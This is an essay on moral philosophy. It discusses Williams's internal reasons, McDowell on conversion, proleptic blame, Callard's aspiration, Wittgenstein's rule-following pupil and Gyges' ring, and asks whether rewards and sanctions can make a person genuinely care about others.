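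The argument also needs to exclude the possibility that someone might start out wanting rewards and end up caring about people, and its premises don't do this. It is plausible that nobody could make this change by reasoning. A man who helps his neighbour for money can work out that he should keep helping while the money lasts, but he can't conclude from thinking about the money that the neighbour matters. However, people also change without reasoning, for example by having a baby or nursing a friend. The argument therefore shows at most that nobody can reason their way from wanting the reward to caring about the person.

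### Owen Wingrave and the army

Bernard Williams based a theory of reasons on a similar thought. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story who comes from a family of soldiers. Owen's relatives insist he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life, and joining would serve nothing he cares about. Williams thinks the family has reasons to want Owen to enlist, but Owen has no reason to enlist.

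Williams (1995), in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, holds that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". He calls such reasons internal, and thinks there are no external reasons, which a person would have whatever his motives were.

Williams allows people more reasons than this suggests. Queloz (2024) points out in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that Williams counts loyalties, emotional reactions and projects among a person's motivations, as well as desires. A person may also have reasons he hasn't noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) repeats his example of a man who wants a gin and is about to drink a glass of petrol by mistake. The man has a reason not to drink it, because he would put the glass down if he knew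 what was in it. A bank robber probably has internal reasons to stop robbing banks too, since he is likely to want other people's love and respect. But if he cares about nothing he would gain by stopping, he has no reason to stop. We can still demand that he stop, and lock him up.

Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts. If a consideration has no connection with anything Owen cares about, he could never act on it while he understood his situation properly, so it is hard to see what would make it a reason for him.

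When a man pulls a toddler out of a pond, his concern for children may be what makes the danger a reason for him to act, even though he thinks only about the toddler. Queloz compares this to eyesight. We need eyes to see, but we don't see our own eyes when we look at something. The comparison is his answer to the worry that tying reasons to desires makes decent people self-absorbed, as if they had to consult their own desires before helping someone.

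Philosophers still disagree about the theory. Kant thought that anyone who reasons well will recognise moral demands, whatever he happens to want. Williams counts this as a limiting case of his own view, since everyone could still reach those reasons by deliberating, but he doesn't think reasoning can do what Kant claimed. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero finds several newer arguments for internal reasons insufficient.

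Williams also describes a man who treats his wife badly. When someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, because she is his wife, he says he doesn't care. We can call him selfish and brutal, but Williams asks what we add by insisting that he also has a reason to be nicer. Presumably, we want to add that he has made a mistake he could find by thinking harder. If Williams is right, there may be no such mistake. The threat of a fine would give the husband an internal reason to be polite to her, but only as a way to avoid the fine.

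### McDowell and the convert

John McDowell agrees that such a man may be unable to reason his way from his present motives to caring about his wife. But McDowell (2012), in *Might there be external reasons?*, doubts that this settles what reasons the man has. Williams assumes that if there were external reasons, a person would have to come to see them by deliberating correctly. But most people learn to see ethical reasons through their upbringing rather than by deliberating, and an adult whose upbringing went wrong might need something like a religious conversion. On McDowell's view, he would then see a reason he had all along, just as someone who learns to appreciate Bartók's quartets hears what was always in them.

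Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant-colonel regularly lends army money to a merchant called Trifonov, who trades with it at a fair and returns it with interest and a present. When Trifonov hears that another officer is about to replace the colonel, he keeps the last 4,500 roubles and denies ever receiving any money. Faulkner imagines that the colonel had trusted him as a friend. Trifonov may understand the word "friend", but no reasoning from his own advantage will lead him to conclude that he must repay one. Faulkner thinks this is typical of conversion, in which a person can neither see nor work out from his old way of thinking what he will believe afterwards.

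In a reply in the same volume as McDowell's essay, Williams objected that McDowell had changed the subject from this particular man to an ideal one. A man with little self-control, for example, has a good reason not to keep whisky in the house, even though a properly brought-up person can safely do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that learning to see something gives a person new internal reasons, but this does not show that he had external reasons before.

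McDowell could answer the whisky objection by asking what a properly brought-up person would advise the drinker to do, instead of what such a person would do in his own house. That seems a fair repair, but it doesn't explain why the advice gives the drinker a reason if it has no connection to anything he cares about. Neither philosopher has a decisive argument on this point.

Williams and McDowell disagree less about what might change someone. Williams accepts that conversion can transform a life that practical reasoning cannot. They disagree about whether conversion would lead Trifonov to see a reason he already had or give him a new one.

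Conversion is close to useless as a method, though, because no one can plan it. Saul became a Christian while he was on his way to Damascus to arrest Christians. A prison governor can't schedule a prisoner's conversion, but he can introduce the prisoner to people worth admiring, and he may need incentives to get the prisoner to meet them.

### Blaming someone in advance

Other people can act more deliberately by blaming him. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams writes that blame often rests on the fiction that the other person's claim was already a reason for the wrongdoer. But treating him as someone who gives weight to ethical reasons "may help to make him into such a person". Philosophers call such blame proleptic, meaning that we treat something as already true in the hope of making it true. A parent does something similar by lending the car to a not very trustworthy teenager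 and saying "I trust you".

*Respect and the Efficacy of Blame* (Tsai 2017) explains how this could work. A man walks into a colleague's office without knocking. He sees nothing wrong with it because he doesn't care about other people's privacy, but he does want this colleague's respect. When she blames him, she presupposes that he already has a reason to knock. Her blame makes him realise that her respect depends on whether he takes her privacy seriously, and this gives him the internal reason that she presupposed.

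On Bagley's account in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, the blame seems less of a fiction. A person's existing attitudes may support several sound conclusions that give different weight to the same consideration, so there may be no definite answer to how much reason he had to knock. The colleague need not be pretending when she presses him towards one of the conclusions already open to him.

Blame of this kind is partly an incentive, since it threatens the man with the loss of something he wants, but Tsai denies that it is only an incentive. The colleague also wants the man to accept that she had a legitimate complaint, whereas someone who trains a dog with a rolled-up newspaper doesn't need the dog to agree that it deserved to be hit. This may be one difference between blame and the fine at the Haifa day-care centres. A teacher who told a late parent that she had missed her own daughter's supper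 because of him would have given him something to consider besides the fine.

Queloz argues in *The Self-Effacing Functionality of Blame* that blame is useful only if people blame for moral reasons and not for its effects. A manager who expresses disappointment because he learned on a course that it gets results does not meet this condition.

Tsai calls the immediate result of successful blame second-best. The man knocks because he wants respect, and he may come to care about privacy itself only after he has knocked for some time. Tsai relies here on Aristotle's idea of habituation, so his account has the same gap. The man could also get respect more easily by only seeming to care, and some charming swindlers diagnosed with psychopathy are very good at this.

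In what Tsai calls the hard case, a person cares neither about the moral consideration nor about anyone's opinion of him, so blame gives him no motive to change. Callicles comes fairly close, since he despises the many whose blame is supposed to tame him. The gangster would mind if his mother blamed him, so her blame might influence him, provided she objected to what he does to shopkeepers.

It also matters who does the blaming, because blame draws people into the group that blames them. If men laugh at a boy for flinching at his first dog-fight, and he wants their respect, he will learn not to flinch. Tsai has a related worry about blame from decent groups. When the blamer's values are very far from the wrongdoer's, he changes because of her hold over him and hardly at all because he sees her point, so effective blame begins to look like manipulation or coercion.

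### Chocolate for listening to a symphony

The philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in people who set out to change themselves. Their difficulty is that someone who doesn't yet love music can't go to concerts out of love for it. L. A. Paul has raised a similar problem about choosing to have a first child. People can't know beforehand what it will be like, and the experience changes what they want, so they have no reliable way to weigh the choice. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard replies that people usually acquire a value gradually, through work she calls aspiration, rather than in a single decision.

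One of Callard's examples is a student who takes a class because she wants to learn to appreciate classical music. Symphonies still bore her, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens to one all the way through. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic too, though here the word applies to something the student does for herself. Her present reason for listening stands in for a better one that she expects to have later, and she knows this. She wouldn't need the chocolate if she could already hear what other people hear, and she sees needing it as a shortcoming.

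MacIntyre's chess-playing child also gets sweets, but he has no complaint about his own motives and would be content to have the candy without the chess. The student could eat the chocolate now and skip the slow movement, but she would be cheating herself. She uses the reward to get past her boredom because she already believes she is missing something in the music. A person can therefore aspire to value something only if they already partly see its value. An outsider who doesn't suspect he is missing anything can't aspire to care about people, however many rewards he gets.

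He might still want to be a caring person for some other purpose. Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value he thinks he already understands, such as money or fame. Hume's knave is merely ambitious if he tries to become honest because honest men get better offers, since he wants the offers and sees honesty as a means to them.

However, several people who looked like outsiders could aspire. The man from the sawmill is troubled by his own violence and can't stop it. Connor, in Solis's story about Aristotle, still has a faint wish to live moderately. While waiting with his mother at the hospital, the gangster might find that the woman in the next chair is a shopkeeper's mother, and go home uneasy. People like these could benefit from setting themselves a reward, and somebody else might help them stick to it. Callard's account offers much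 less to Patrick, who knows his duty and doesn't think anything is wrong with him.

### The pupil who adds two

All of these methods rely on the learner going on by himself in the way his teachers hope. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write out number series. His teacher has checked his work up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to keep adding two beyond that, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher protests, but the pupil doesn't understand and thinks he has gone on in the same way as before.

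The teacher can't point to an earlier mistake, because there wasn't one. Everything the pupil did up to 1,000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". Telling him to do the same thing each time won't help, since he believes he already is. More examples would rule out this misunderstanding but leave countless others possible.

A boy who has learned at nursery school to be kind could go wrong in a similar way. He shares with his classmates and comforts them when they fall over, but later ignores a new boy who doesn't speak their language. He may have taken the lesson to be only about friends, in which case he isn't disobeying anyone.

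Almost every real pupil writes 1,002. Wittgenstein explains this by saying that people share natural reactions, and that teaching depends on them. Pointing works because people look in the direction of the finger, and we would have trouble teaching someone who naturally looked back towards the wrist. Similarly, a child who is already upset when others cry needs few examples to learn about kindness. Someone without that reaction might need a great many, and would still be more likely to go on in a way nobody expected.

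This difficulty affects every kind of training, including a loving upbringing, so it isn't a special objection to incentives. But incentives do add one particular risk, that a learner can misunderstand the lesson as "do what gets rewarded". Whenever a teacher rewards the right act, both "help people who need it" and "help when you'll be rewarded" fit what the child did, so adding more rewarded cases can't show which rule the child has learned.

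### What the shepherd did with the ring

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates a story about a shepherd, either Gyges or one of his ancestors, who serves the king of Lydia. The shepherd finds a gold ring and discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns it on his finger. He gets himself sent to the palace, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that an apparently just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one.

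Until he found the ring, the shepherd had presumably looked after the flock and kept out of trouble. His years of good conduct could have come from loyalty or from fear, and the king could not have told which by watching him. Trifonov's record was similar, though no magic was involved. He repaid every loan while the colonel could still be useful to him and stopped when he heard that the colonel was being replaced.

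A safe lesson to draw from the story is that conduct under sanctions doesn't reveal motives. This is why the test suggested for the boys at Mendota required them to think that nobody was watching. But a clever person may suspect that he is still being watched. If the shepherd had thought the ring was a trick, he would have gone back to his sheep, and the king would have learned nothing about his motives. The story doesn't prove Glaucon's claim about everyone, because he made it up or passed it on to support a view of human nature, and real toddlers help people who don't know the toddlers are there. Nor does it prove that the shepherd never cared about his king, since sudden power might corrupt a man who had been sincere.

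Glaucon's challenge also bears on how long good behaviour will last. He describes justice as a bargain that people make because each is too weak to wrong others safely. Williams notes that such a bargain is unstable when someone is cleverer, more persuasive and more resourceful than the rest. Penalties that kept him honest as a junior clerk may not deter him once he runs the firm. If he has no other reason to keep his word, his colleagues need sanctions that grow as fast as his power does, and he will have some say over them.

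### Converts who are grateful

Suppose instead that the man's motives change completely. He no longer needs watching, he acts well even when Gyges' ring makes him invisible, and he thanks the people who changed him. His thanks do not prove that they did him good.

But Williams's brainwashed recruit is grateful to his sect too. Any process that produces a belief can also produce the belief that the process was good, so his approval is another effect of what the sect did to him and can't be independent evidence that the process was good.

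This is why Williams asks whether the change relieved a general incapacity, like the suicidal teenager's despair. Such an incapacity must show up in more than the person's failure to agree with those who wanted to change him. It must also be the lack of an ability that we expect human beings to have as part of functioning properly.

Some outsiders would pass this test. A callous child who can't tell when people are frightened will misjudge his friends as well as his victims, and if treatment helps him notice fear, he gains an ability he can use everywhere. The man from the sawmill would plainly be better off if he could control his temper. Trifonov's case is harder. He reads people well, plans ahead and runs a profitable business, so the only incapacity anyone can find in him may be that he doesn't value friendship as the colonel does. Calling that an incapacity requires a view of what a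 human life should include, which Trifonov might reject.

We might still be glad if Trifonov came to value friendship. The colonel would get his money back, and Trifonov's later friends could rely on him. Those are good reasons for wanting him to change, but they concern other people's interests, and nobody should present them to him as a cure.
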